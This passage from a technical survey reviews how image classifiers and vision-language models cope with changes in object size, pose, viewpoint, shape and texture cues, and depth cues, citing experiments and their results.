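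This result also shows that lost detail can't be the main reason for a score near 10%. After suitable training, a network can name more than half of the 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, so the small pictures must contain enough detail to identify that many. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, however, because the network could have learned that a pasted rectangle marks the object to be named.

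### Shrinking the whole picture

The comparison of 20 ImageNet classifiers by Kirupakaran, from September 2026, used a simpler manipulation, which was to shrink the entire picture. Let A(s) be a classifier's accuracy when the picture has s times its normal size. The **characteristic scale** is the smallest size at which the classifier keeps a chosen share τ of its normal accuracy:

s_c = min { s : A(s)/A(1) ≥ τ }

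If τ is 0.9 and a classifier is 80% accurate at full size, its characteristic scale is the smallest size at which it is at least 72% accurate. A classifier with a lower characteristic scale tolerates more shrinking. Kirupakaran does not state which τ the study used, so the values can be compared among the 20 classifiers but not with those from other studies.

More accurate classifiers tolerated more shrinking. The correlation between normal accuracy and characteristic scale was −0.89, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to −0.78, and the fitted line was

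s_c = 1.639 − 1.282 A(1)

The formula gives a characteristic scale of 0.74 for a classifier with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Once accuracy was known, the number of weights in a network added almost nothing to the prediction. The type of architecture did not add significantly either, although 20 classifiers from seven families are too few to rule out a modest effect. As reported earlier, the stability of the internal features was unrelated to the characteristic scale. Deng and colleagues and Gruver and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy for other transformations, but the link does not show what causes the tolerance.

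Kirupakaran also calculated each classifier's distance from the fitted line by subtracting the predicted characteristic scale from the observed one. By the paper's own definition, a larger characteristic scale means that the classifier needs a larger picture, so a positive difference indicates less tolerance than expected, although the paper describes it as greater tolerance. Swin-T, a transformer with a difference of +0.057, is therefore less tolerant than its accuracy predicts, and the small convolutional network MobileNetV2, with −0.055, is more tolerant.

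A more basic limitation is that the background shrinks together with the object and still suits it. This test can't distinguish a classifier that recognises small objects from one that recognises small scenes. The five classifiers in Fatima and colleagues' main comparison suggest that the distinction matters. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with centred objects in the last two columns:

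| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | 56-pixel object, own background | 56-pixel object, random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9 | 59.6 | 20.2 |
| Hiera-Base (transformer) | 84.5 | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| MViTv2-small (transformer) | 83.8 | 41.4 | 5.4 |
| CoAtNet (convolution and attention) | 83.6 | 40.8 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 |

ResNet-50 is the least accurate of the five on ordinary pictures but the second most accurate on small objects with random backgrounds. Five classifiers are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in training as well as design. But the comparison is a reason not to use ordinary accuracy, or a test that shrinks whole pictures, to predict how a classifier will handle a small object in an unusual place.

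### Networks with the same filters at several sizes

A designer can build tolerance of size into the network instead of relying on training pictures, much as ConvNeXt-C4 builds in quarter turns. An ordinary convolutional filter has a fixed width in pixels, so one that covers a whole eye in a small picture of a cat may cover only the corner of the eye when the picture is twice as large. Gaussian derivative networks address this by applying each filter at several widths.

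Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, developed and tested an early version ("covariant" is their word for equivariant). Each layer first blurs its input with a bell-shaped Gaussian curve of width σ. It then measures how quickly the blurred picture L changes from place to place. The first derivatives, Lx and Ly, are large at edges, and the second derivatives, such as Lxx, are large at thin lines and spots. The layer adds them up with learned weights C:

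J = C₀ + C₁σLx + C₂σLy + ½(C₃σ²Lxx + 2C₄σ²Lxy + C₅σ²Lyy)

Training determines the weights, which set the pattern a filter responds to, while σ sets the filter's size.

The factors σ and σ² make the response independent of the picture's size. Suppose the picture becomes k times as large and the blur becomes k times as wide. The blurred picture then has the same values as before at corresponding points, but they are k times as far apart, so each slope falls to Lx/k. Multiplying by the new width kσ gives

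kσ × Lx/k = σLx

which is the original value. Second derivatives fall by a factor of k², and the square of the width cancels this in the same way. The same weights therefore give the same response to the enlarged picture, provided that the blur is enlarged too.

An object's size in the picture isn't known in advance, so the network processes the picture in several parallel **scale channels**. All channels share the same weights, but each starts with a different blur width. Most of the experiments used six channels, with starting widths from 0.35 to 2 pixels, each about 1.41 (√2) times the one before. Enlarging the picture by √2 then moves the responses along by one channel. For example, if four channels give "cat" the scores 1, 2, 7 and 3, the scores for the enlarged picture might be 0, 1, 2 and 7.

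The last step selects the highest score, here 7 in both cases, or averages the channels, so the result no longer depends on which channel responded. With further enlargement, however, the 7 would move past the last channel and be lost. The invariance is also exact only if the picture has unlimited detail and is enlarged by a whole power of √2.

### Tests at sizes missing from training

Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained networks with parallel scale channels on pictures of one size and tested them at nine sizes, from half to double the original. On the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, a six-layer network reached about 93% accuracy at the training size, and lost 4 to 7 points at half size and almost nothing at double size. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached 85% to 86% and lost 7 to 10 points at either end of the range. A version with only one scale channel did far worse at the new sizes, so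 the parallel channels caused the improvement.

To check that the mechanism worked as intended, the researchers recorded which channel contributed most to each answer. That channel's blur width rose in proportion to the size of the picture, so the channel roughly indicates how large the object appears, but not its real size.

*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) extended the design to 18 layers and added skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by about 7 points to 92% at the training size and by as much as 12 points on enlarged pictures, so it also varied less with size. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the new network reached 88% to 89%. With the best ways of combining channels, its accuracy did not fall when the pictures doubled in size, but it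 fell by about 9 to 11 points when they shrank by half.

Lost detail probably explains part of the drop at small sizes, but Perzanowski and Lindeberg suspect that the padding in the STL-10 test images also contributed. To keep the frame the same size, they filled the space around each shrunken photograph with mirror images of its edges, which can add false parts of objects.

They also compared their Gaussian derivative network with DISCO, an earlier scale-equivariant design. On CIFAR-10, a DISCO network with about five times as many weights was nearly 4 points more accurate at the training size. It was less accurate than the Gaussian derivative network once the size differed by a factor of about 1.4, and its accuracy fell steeply on larger images. Equivariance in the layers evidently does not guarantee good results at new sizes. On STL-10, the comparison was somewhat unfair to DISCO because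 the test frames were twice as wide as the training frames. Cropping them to the training width raised DISCO's accuracy at the training size by about 6 points, compared with 3 for the Gaussian derivative network.

These experiments used small pictures and at most 16 classes, and running several channels takes more computation and memory than running one. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and STL-10 were also resized whole, as in Kirupakaran's study, which matters more for the question of context. The theorem guarantees the same answer only when everything in the picture grows or shrinks together, so a network can pass such a test perfectly and still depend on the background.

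### When only the object changes size

Objects in a real scene can change size in the image independently of each other. When a dog walks towards the camera, it grows in the picture while the trees behind it stay the same size. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this local scaling and presents an addition to existing networks designed to handle it.

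Their mathematical model treats the picture as a rubber sheet that can stretch in some places and contract in others without folding. A one-dimensional example is a strip running from 0 to 1, where the point at 1/3 moves to 1/4, the point at 2/3 moves to 3/4, and the parts between them stretch or shrink evenly. The middle third now takes up half the strip, so anything there is 1.5 times as large, while the outer thirds are three quarters of their original size. The rubber sheet is only an approximation because its changes are reversible, whereas real local scaling often loses information, as when a dog comes closer and hides some of the grass behind it.

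A **canonicalizer** estimates how a picture has been stretched and undoes it, so that the rest of the network always receives a standard version. Let h(x) be the stretch estimated for picture x, and suppose the estimate follows any additional stretch g correctly, meaning that h(g·x) = g·h(x). Undoing the estimated stretch then gives

h(g·x)⁻¹·(g·x) = h(x)⁻¹·g⁻¹·g·x = h(x)⁻¹·x

The stretch g cancels out, so the result is the same as for the original picture. A trained estimator meets the condition only approximately. Rahman and colleagues' estimator refines its estimate step by step until the estimate stops changing, and they apply it to the features inside the network as well as to the picture.

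The first test of the canonicalizer used pictures of three handwritten digits, each resized independently by a factor between 0.4 and 2. The networks had to read the whole number after training on only 6,000 pictures. ResNet's accuracy rose from 93.1% with augmentation alone to 96.1% with the canonicalizer. Its invariance error, the average squared difference between its outputs for resized versions of a picture, fell by more than half. The other five networks in the test also improved.

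On ImageNet, the gains were much smaller. Rahman and colleagues cut out the main object, filled the hole, and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. Averaged over these sizes, the accuracy of the transformer Swin rose from 77.94% to 78.32%, and its invariance error fell by only about 1%. The results at individual sizes show how little the canonicalizer changed Swin's dependence on size:

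| Object size | Swin | Swin with canonicalizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 74.66% | 75.31% |
| 1.0 | 79.55% | 79.86% |
| 1.3 | 78.53% | 78.73% |

Shrinking the object to 0.7 times its size lowered the original network's accuracy by 4.9 points and the modified network's by 4.6. Nearly half of the gain on small objects was therefore a general improvement that also appeared at the original size. Augmentation with stretched pictures helped even less, raising Swin's average accuracy by 0.02 points. A version of the canonicalizer that straightened only the input picture reduced the average to 74.67%, apparently because it distorted the photographs.

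The difference between digits and photographs may have several causes. The digits varied in size over a range of five to one, so there was more to correct, and their plain background could be stretched without harm. ImageNet pretraining also includes many objects at slightly different sizes, which leaves less room for improvement between 0.7 and 1.3. The experiment did not include objects as small as those in Fatima and colleagues' test, where the failures were largest.

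### How small an object vision-language models can find

Vision-language models face a related limit because they divide a picture into tokens, the units they process, and accept only a limited number per picture. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested 12 of these models in October 2026. The models received a picture and an example of the target, and had to report the position of every copy in the picture. This task measures finding objects rather than classifying them, but it gives the best current evidence of how small an object such models can detect.

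Shi and colleagues express an object's size as its width in tokens:

width in tokens = m × s / t

where m is the object's width in the original picture in pixels, s is the factor by which the picture is resized before the model processes it, and t is the width of a token in pixels. One architectural drawing in their study was 11,236 pixels wide, with symbols about 74 pixels across. To fit it into 2,500 tokens of 32 pixels each, the picture had to shrink so much that a symbol was only 13 pixels wide, or 0.4 tokens.

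On artificial test pictures, recall (the share of targets a model found) rose gradually with the target's width in tokens. The width at which a model found half the targets ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 tokens. For Gemini 3.8, Shi and colleagues could change the number of tokens while sending the same picture. As the model used more tokens, recall for targets 8 pixels wide rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.71, so the detail in the picture they sent was not the only limit on recall.

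Newer models need fewer tokens per object. To reach a recall of 0.9 with equally few false reports, Gemini 3.8 needed targets 0.76 tokens wide, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29. Both receive about 1,090 tokens per picture, or 33 along each side, so the smallest reliable target shrank from about 2.3% to 0.9% of the picture's width.

Most ImageNet classifiers failed to recognise 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, even though the objects took up 25% of the picture's width. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' result because the tasks differ. Their models were given an example of what to look for, while a classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels without any indication of which part of the picture the label should describe. A classifier may detect a small dog and still output "gondola" because the rest of the picture supports that label more strongly.

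Crowding also caused models to miss objects. With the size of the targets and the number of tokens held constant, Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two but only 22% of them when there were 96. Newer models cope better with crowded pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57% of 96 targets and Sonnet 5.5 found all of them, while GPT-5.4 found 85% and GPT-5.6 found 99%. But on real drawings, GPT-5.6's recall still fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers packed eight sections of a drawing into one picture without shrinking them. A test of size must therefore keep the number of objects and the amount of clutter constant, or failures caused by crowding may be mistaken for effects of size.

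A user can work around the limit by cutting a large picture into overlapping sections and sending each one separately, so that every object covers more tokens. Shi and colleagues chose the sections so that targets were at least 1.5 tokens wide. On 34 architectural drawings, this raised Gemini 3.8's recall from 0.62 to 0.90 and Gemini 4's from 0.85 to 0.98. Both models needed about 7.5 times as many tokens as they did for the whole drawing. Doubling an object's width in tokens requires about four times as many tokens to cover the same picture.

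Simply sending a larger picture is less reliable. On the 14 largest drawings, GPT-5.6 had an F1 score of 0.89 with pictures reduced to 1,600 pixels but only 0.33 in its high-resolution mode, even though each symbol covered more tokens in that mode. The F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of reports that are correct.

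## Recognising objects when viewpoint, outline or surface changes

Turning an object in depth hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, whereas rotating or enlarging a picture only rearranges what it already shows. A house and a film-set façade can look identical from the front and quite different from the side, so the front view alone doesn't determine the side view. In the notation used earlier, the transformation g now acts on the object instead of the image x, so g·x is not well defined. Testing invariance to viewpoint therefore requires new photographs or a three-dimensional computer model of the object.

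A correct label from a new viewpoint doesn't show how the network recognised the object. It might recognise a leopard from behind by its spots alone, or by its outline, having learned a separate outline for each viewing direction and nothing about the leopard's three-dimensional shape. Recognition from new viewpoints, reliance on shape or texture, and knowledge of three-dimensional shape are therefore separate, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

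### Unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object upright and at odd angles, with no background so that context could not help. People and networks chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some people saw each picture for only a fraction of a second, then flickering noise to interrupt further processing.

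| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP (matches pictures with text) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Because guessing alone would score 50%, a score of 67.1% is equivalent to knowing 34% of the answers and guessing the rest. The same classifiers scored 91% to 100% on objects turned only 10 degrees from their usual pose, so the artificial look of the pictures is not the main cause of the low score.

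The choice of poses made the test harder for networks. For each object, Ollikka and colleagues used another classifier, EfficientNet, to pick one pose that it recognised and, where they could find one, a second that it got wrong. Its wrong answer became the second label. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others. In an earlier study, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two averages by that failure rate gives a rough estimate of about 76% for the classifiers on unselected poses. People with unlimited time were almost perfect on both sets, so a large gap between people and classifiers remains.

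The vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current models. But Gemini's score shows that a model from that period could already match people on this task. The experiment doesn't show why Gemini's score differed from the others'.

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

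κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture when they are both right or both wrong about it. If each is right 70% of the time, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors. For example, all the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

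Training on rotated pictures does not solve the problem. According to Ollikka and colleagues, Abbas and Deny's *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) surveyed 37 networks and found that those trained this way coped well with rotation in the picture plane but still had trouble with rotation in depth. The survey concluded that data augmentation offers no easy fix, because it would require collecting a very large number of pictures of objects in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues also cite several studies, including work by Madan and colleagues (2022), in which accuracy fell substantially for unusual poses. Perin and Deny's digits with one missing pose are a simpler case of the same difficulty.

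### Varying camera, light and background separately

Photographs of unusual viewpoints often differ in lighting and background too. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, separate these factors with a collection of 2,618 three-dimensional models covering 560 ImageNet classes. A program renders each model on demand under nine independent settings:

- the camera's direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll
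- the light's direction, elevation and power
- the background's hue and saturation.

An automatic search first checked that each object model could be recognised at all. Even AlexNet, a network from 2012, labelled 98.6% of the object models correctly under at least one combination of settings. Failures under other settings are therefore mostly due to those settings and not to badly made object models.

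For the main experiment, Galella and colleagues took 100 of the classes, rendered 5,000 pictures of each object and tested 20 ImageNet classifiers. They measured each answer by its margin:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

A positive margin means a correct label. Unlike accuracy, the margin also shows how close a classifier came to changing its answer. The researchers then put all quantities on a common scale and fitted equations that predict the margin from the nine settings.

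Camera distance had the largest effect in the linear equation, and the margin shrank as the camera moved away. Roll, elevation and background saturation also mattered considerably, and lighting mattered less. Elevation had a strong effect in an equation with squared terms, because margins were lowest when the camera was very high or very low. The linear equation partly misses this pattern because the losses at the two ends cancel out. Distance and elevation were among the three most important settings for all 20 classifiers, whatever their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

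Distance matters mainly because it changes the object's size in the image, and here again size affects recognition, but without a familiar background to compensate. Distance's rank as the largest effect also depends on the range tested. The camera's distance varied by a factor of eight, and a narrower range would have produced a smaller effect on the common scale. Galella and colleagues attribute the failures to distances and elevations that are presumably rare in ImageNet. They didn't measure how rare these are, but Fatima and colleagues found that most ImageNet objects fill much of the frame, which supports the explanation for distance.

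Classifiers with equal accuracy can still be sensitive to different changes in an image. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were equally accurate on ImageNet and on the rendered pictures, but reacted differently to background saturation and light power. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, resembled the transformers more than it resembled older convolutional networks. MAPS does not yet vary texture, hide parts of objects or place objects in scenes, so it can't show which features of an object a classifier uses.

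### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test of that kind comes from Geirhos and colleagues' paper of 2019, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. These are counter-cue examples for any network that identifies animals by their skin. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the resulting set of 1,280 pictures in 16 categories and its score:

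shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, whereas standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70% to 80% of cases.

Shape bias resembles the tracking coefficient, but it is a proportion of answers. A score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the matching answers followed the shape, not that any one answer lay a quarter of the way from elephant to cat.

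The score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network whose answers match the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. When all 1,000 labels were allowed, the answers of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks matched the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither. People had trouble with the textures too. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, their answers agreed at only 0.29 for the textures, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

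The pictures also favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. The textures also contain pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested the first objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) by erasing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although neither the objects' shapes nor the networks had changed.

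Kim and colleagues' alternative test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and averages 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's full ranking of the labels. A correct label in second place counts 0.5, and one in hundredth place counts 0.01. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But the researchers had picked ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, so the near-even score partly reflects their selection.

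### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or into a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures:

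| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

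Local shape was the most important cue in every row. The same ResNet-50 architecture kept 28% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle when trained with a basic recipe and 62% when trained with a modern one. CLIP's results were closest to people's. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

A network can follow texture when shape and texture conflict and still depend on shape in ordinary pictures, so these results need not contradict Geirhos and colleagues. Suppose a network adds up points from shape and texture for each label. A cat's shape gives "cat" 3 points and "fox" 1. Its fur gives "cat" 4 and "fox" 4.2, because cat and fox fur look alike. An elephant's skin gives "elephant" 4.

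| Picture | Cat | Fox | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 7 | 5.2 | 0 | cat |
| Cat's shape, elephant's skin | 3 | 1 | 4 | elephant |
| Cat without texture | 3 | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without shape | 4 | 4.2 | 0 | fox |

The cue-conflict test would classify this network as biased towards texture, because texture contributes more points. The suppression test would show that it relies on shape, because shape separates a cat from the closest competing class. Both results are correct, because the conflict test measures which cue is stronger when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures which cue the network needs. If shape and texture were each enough to identify a cat, removing either one would have no effect, so the suppression test would show no reliance on either.

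### How much of each cue was removed

A suppression test is fair only if it weakens the cues equally. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Accuracy could have fallen more under shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the cue it targeted.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the dose. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated how well these features separate the categories:

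J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for instance, the damage is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and used grid distortion, which bends a picture as if it were printed on rubber, to disrupt shape. They applied each at many strengths and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

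This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the reason, because Jiang and colleagues also altered the pictures in different ways. Distortion bends an outline without cutting it up, so it leaves small contours more intact than shuffling does. Blur weakens outlines as well as texture, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may be due to weaker outlines. At one typical setting, blur reduced the two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values, while distortion left both texture measures at about 81%. The damage score is also only a rough measure. Jiang and colleagues fitted its features to the same 800 original pictures, so the features separate those pictures particularly well and may make any alteration look more harmful than it is.

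It thus remains unsettled which way convolutional networks are biased, and the result depends on how researchers remove each cue. But in both studies, transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than older convolutional networks under either kind of suppression, although Burgert and colleagues' ConvNeXt models, which are newer convolutional networks, did about as well as their plain vision transformer.

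### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

"Shape" can mean small pieces of contour, such as the curve of an ear, or the way the parts fit together, and much of the disagreement in earlier work comes from this ambiguity. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to shape and predicted human judgements of it. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, after altering silhouettes that the networks had labelled correctly. Scrambling a silhouette's parts made it hard for people to recognise but barely affected the networks, while adding a fine sawtooth to its edge disrupted the networks completely but barely affected people. The two studies are compatible if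 the networks used local contours, which an ordinary silhouette preserves.

*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) extended this work to relations between objects. After further training, AlexNet could tell whether two outlines had the same shape with 82.2% accuracy for the 20 shapes used in training, but it performed close to chance with new shapes. People learned the rule from a few examples and easily applied it to new shapes.

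Shuffling the parts of a photograph is an imperfect test of whether recognition depends on their arrangement, because one large piece can be enough to identify the object. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy under Burgert and colleagues' 3 × 3 shuffle, presumably because a piece showing a whole head was enough. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with object anagrams, which are sets of 16 square pieces made by an image generator. Each set forms one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. A network that ignores arrangement gives the same answer to both pictures and scores zero. With nine possible animals, random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

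The scores varied greatly among the 86 networks. ResNet-50 got both pictures right in 17% of the pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, which uses the same type of transformer but learned from pictures with text, scored 78%. These two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%. Their training data also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that learning from text raised SigLIP's score. DINOv2, trained without labels, scored 61%. The best models approached human performance, so insensitivity to arrangement is no longer a general property of neural networks.

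Training methods designed to increase shape bias barely raised the configural score. Networks trained on repainted pictures, in which texture no longer indicates the category, had a much higher shape bias but about the same configural score. They had apparently learned to use texture less without learning more about how parts fit together.

Two further experiments support the interpretation that high scores depend on combining distant parts. BagNets, which can use only small neighbourhoods of a picture, scored between 1% and 6%, so the seams between pieces are not enough to find the answer. Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could use only patches one or two places away, but hardly changed when they could use only patches further away.

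### Three-dimensional shape

An anagram tests how parts are arranged in a flat picture, so a network could solve it without any information about depth. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) tested for depth more directly by turning findings about human perception into comparisons of the distance between pictures in a network's features. If people see one pair of pictures as more different than another, a human-like network should also place that pair further apart.

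For three-dimensional shape, they used drawings of two boxes facing different ways. They also drew two pairs of flat figures that differed by exactly the same lines but didn't look solid. People find the boxes easier to tell apart than the flat figures. The index for this effect is

(d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between the boxes in the network's features and d₂ the distance between the flat figures. Distances of 6 and 4 would give 0.2, and a positive value matches human perception. In VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the index was near zero or negative in every layer.

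Four other trained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets) also failed this test. None of the five showed surface invariance, the ability to separate a pattern from the curvature of the surface it is printed on. People treat a partly hidden square as similar to a whole one, but none of the five networks did.

The same networks did show other human-like effects without being trained for them. In their features, an image was closer to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down one. The difference between two lines depended on the relative change in length, not the absolute one, which matches Weber's law in human perception. VGG-16 with random weights lacked both effects. But training removed another human-like effect. The untrained network responded more to changes in overall shape than to changes in small details, and the trained network did the reverse. Jacob and colleagues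 suspect this is because distinguishing ImageNet's many similar categories, including about 90 kinds of dog, requires attention to detail.

A network that fails this test may still have information about depth. Jacob and colleagues judged each case by distances in the network's last layer, and a layer can contain information that has little effect on overall distance. The simple drawings were also unlike the photographs used in training, although people handle such drawings without practice. All five networks are old designs. Newer models did much better on the anagrams, so they may not share these failures, but an anagram score can't show that they have overcome them.

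Supplying depth directly may not be enough to produce a human-like representation of shape. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2026) studies networks that receive points sampled from an object's surface instead of a photograph. These networks recognise objects about as well as people do. Evidence suggests that they learn local geometry from training on about 10,000 objects, but Fu and colleagues hypothesised that the networks' representation of global shape is still limited. The experiments vary the density of the points and the object's orientation, local geometry and arrangement of parts.

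The order in which a network sees different views may also matter. Ordinary classifiers learn from unconnected photographs, whereas a person walking round a chair sees one view turn smoothly into the next. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) reports on models trained on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks. The researchers removed different kinds of experience from the training data in turn, and found that varied views linked in time drove shape learning.

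## Telling real size and distance apart from image cues

A classifier can label a chair correctly from a new angle without estimating its size or distance. Other tasks require these estimates, and a model given a single image has to infer them from cues such as apparent size and height in the frame. Experiments that vary these cues independently of distance have found that many models' estimates depend partly on the distance and partly on the cues.

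### What the two cues assume

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead over flat ground from a height H, and f is its focal length in pixels. An object of real size C at distance D then has the apparent size

s = fC/D

and touches the ground at a point

b = fH/D

pixels below the horizon. With H = 1.5 m and f = 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 10 m is 180 pixels wide in the picture and touches the road 150 pixels below the horizon. At 20 m, both numbers halve, to 90 and 75. The car looks smaller, and its base has moved up towards the horizon.

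Either equation can give the distance. The first, D = fC/s, requires the object's real size, so it gives the wrong distance if a toy car is mistaken for a real one. The second, D = fH/b, works for an object of any size but requires the camera's height and the position of the horizon. It also assumes that the ground is flat and the object rests on it. Unlike objects on the ground, ceiling lamps appear lower in the frame the farther away they are.

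Dividing one equation by the other cancels distance and focal length, leaving s/b = C/H. In the example, 180/150 and 90/75 are both 1.2, and 1.2 times the camera height is 1.8 m, the car's true width. Height in the frame can therefore help a model recover real size, provided the model measures it from the horizon. Height misleads a model that treats higher objects as farther away regardless of where the horizon is or what the objects rest on.

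### Early depth networks

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which cue four networks of the time used to estimate distance. They pasted cars into street photographs from KITTI, a collection taken with a camera fixed to a car. Each pasted car simulated a distance of up to three times the original. In one set of pictures, both its size and its position changed as they would in reality. In the other two sets, only one of them changed.

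The networks still estimated distance roughly when only the position changed, but none of their estimates changed when only the size did. The size result was surprising because most objects in KITTI are cars of similar size, which makes apparent size a good cue. But height in the frame was also a reliable cue, since the camera's height hardly varied, and it worked for any object.

Estimating distance from an object's height in the image requires knowing where the horizon is, and the networks only partly corrected for horizon shifts caused by camera tilt. In ordinary KITTI pictures, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth estimates moved 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved, where full correction would give 1 and no correction 0. Measurement error may have lowered this slope, because the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way and the correlation was moderate (0.50).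 A second test cropped the pictures at different heights, which shifted the horizon by up to 30 pixels. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon reported a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth in this test, with a correlation of 0.92.

A network that only partly corrects for camera tilt will misjudge distance. Suppose a car touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon, and the camera tilts so that everything in the image moves down by 10 pixels. If the network moves its estimate of the horizon by only 7.1 pixels, it would place the car 32.9 pixels below the horizon. By the second equation, its distance estimate would be 30/32.9, or 91%, of the true distance. The networks' estimates shifted when van Dijk and de Croon moved the crop.

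MonoDepth also had to detect where an object meets the ground. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road appeared in its depth map as flat road. Adding a dark shadow beneath them, like those under the cars in the training images, made both show up as obstacles.

### Vision-language models when height misleads

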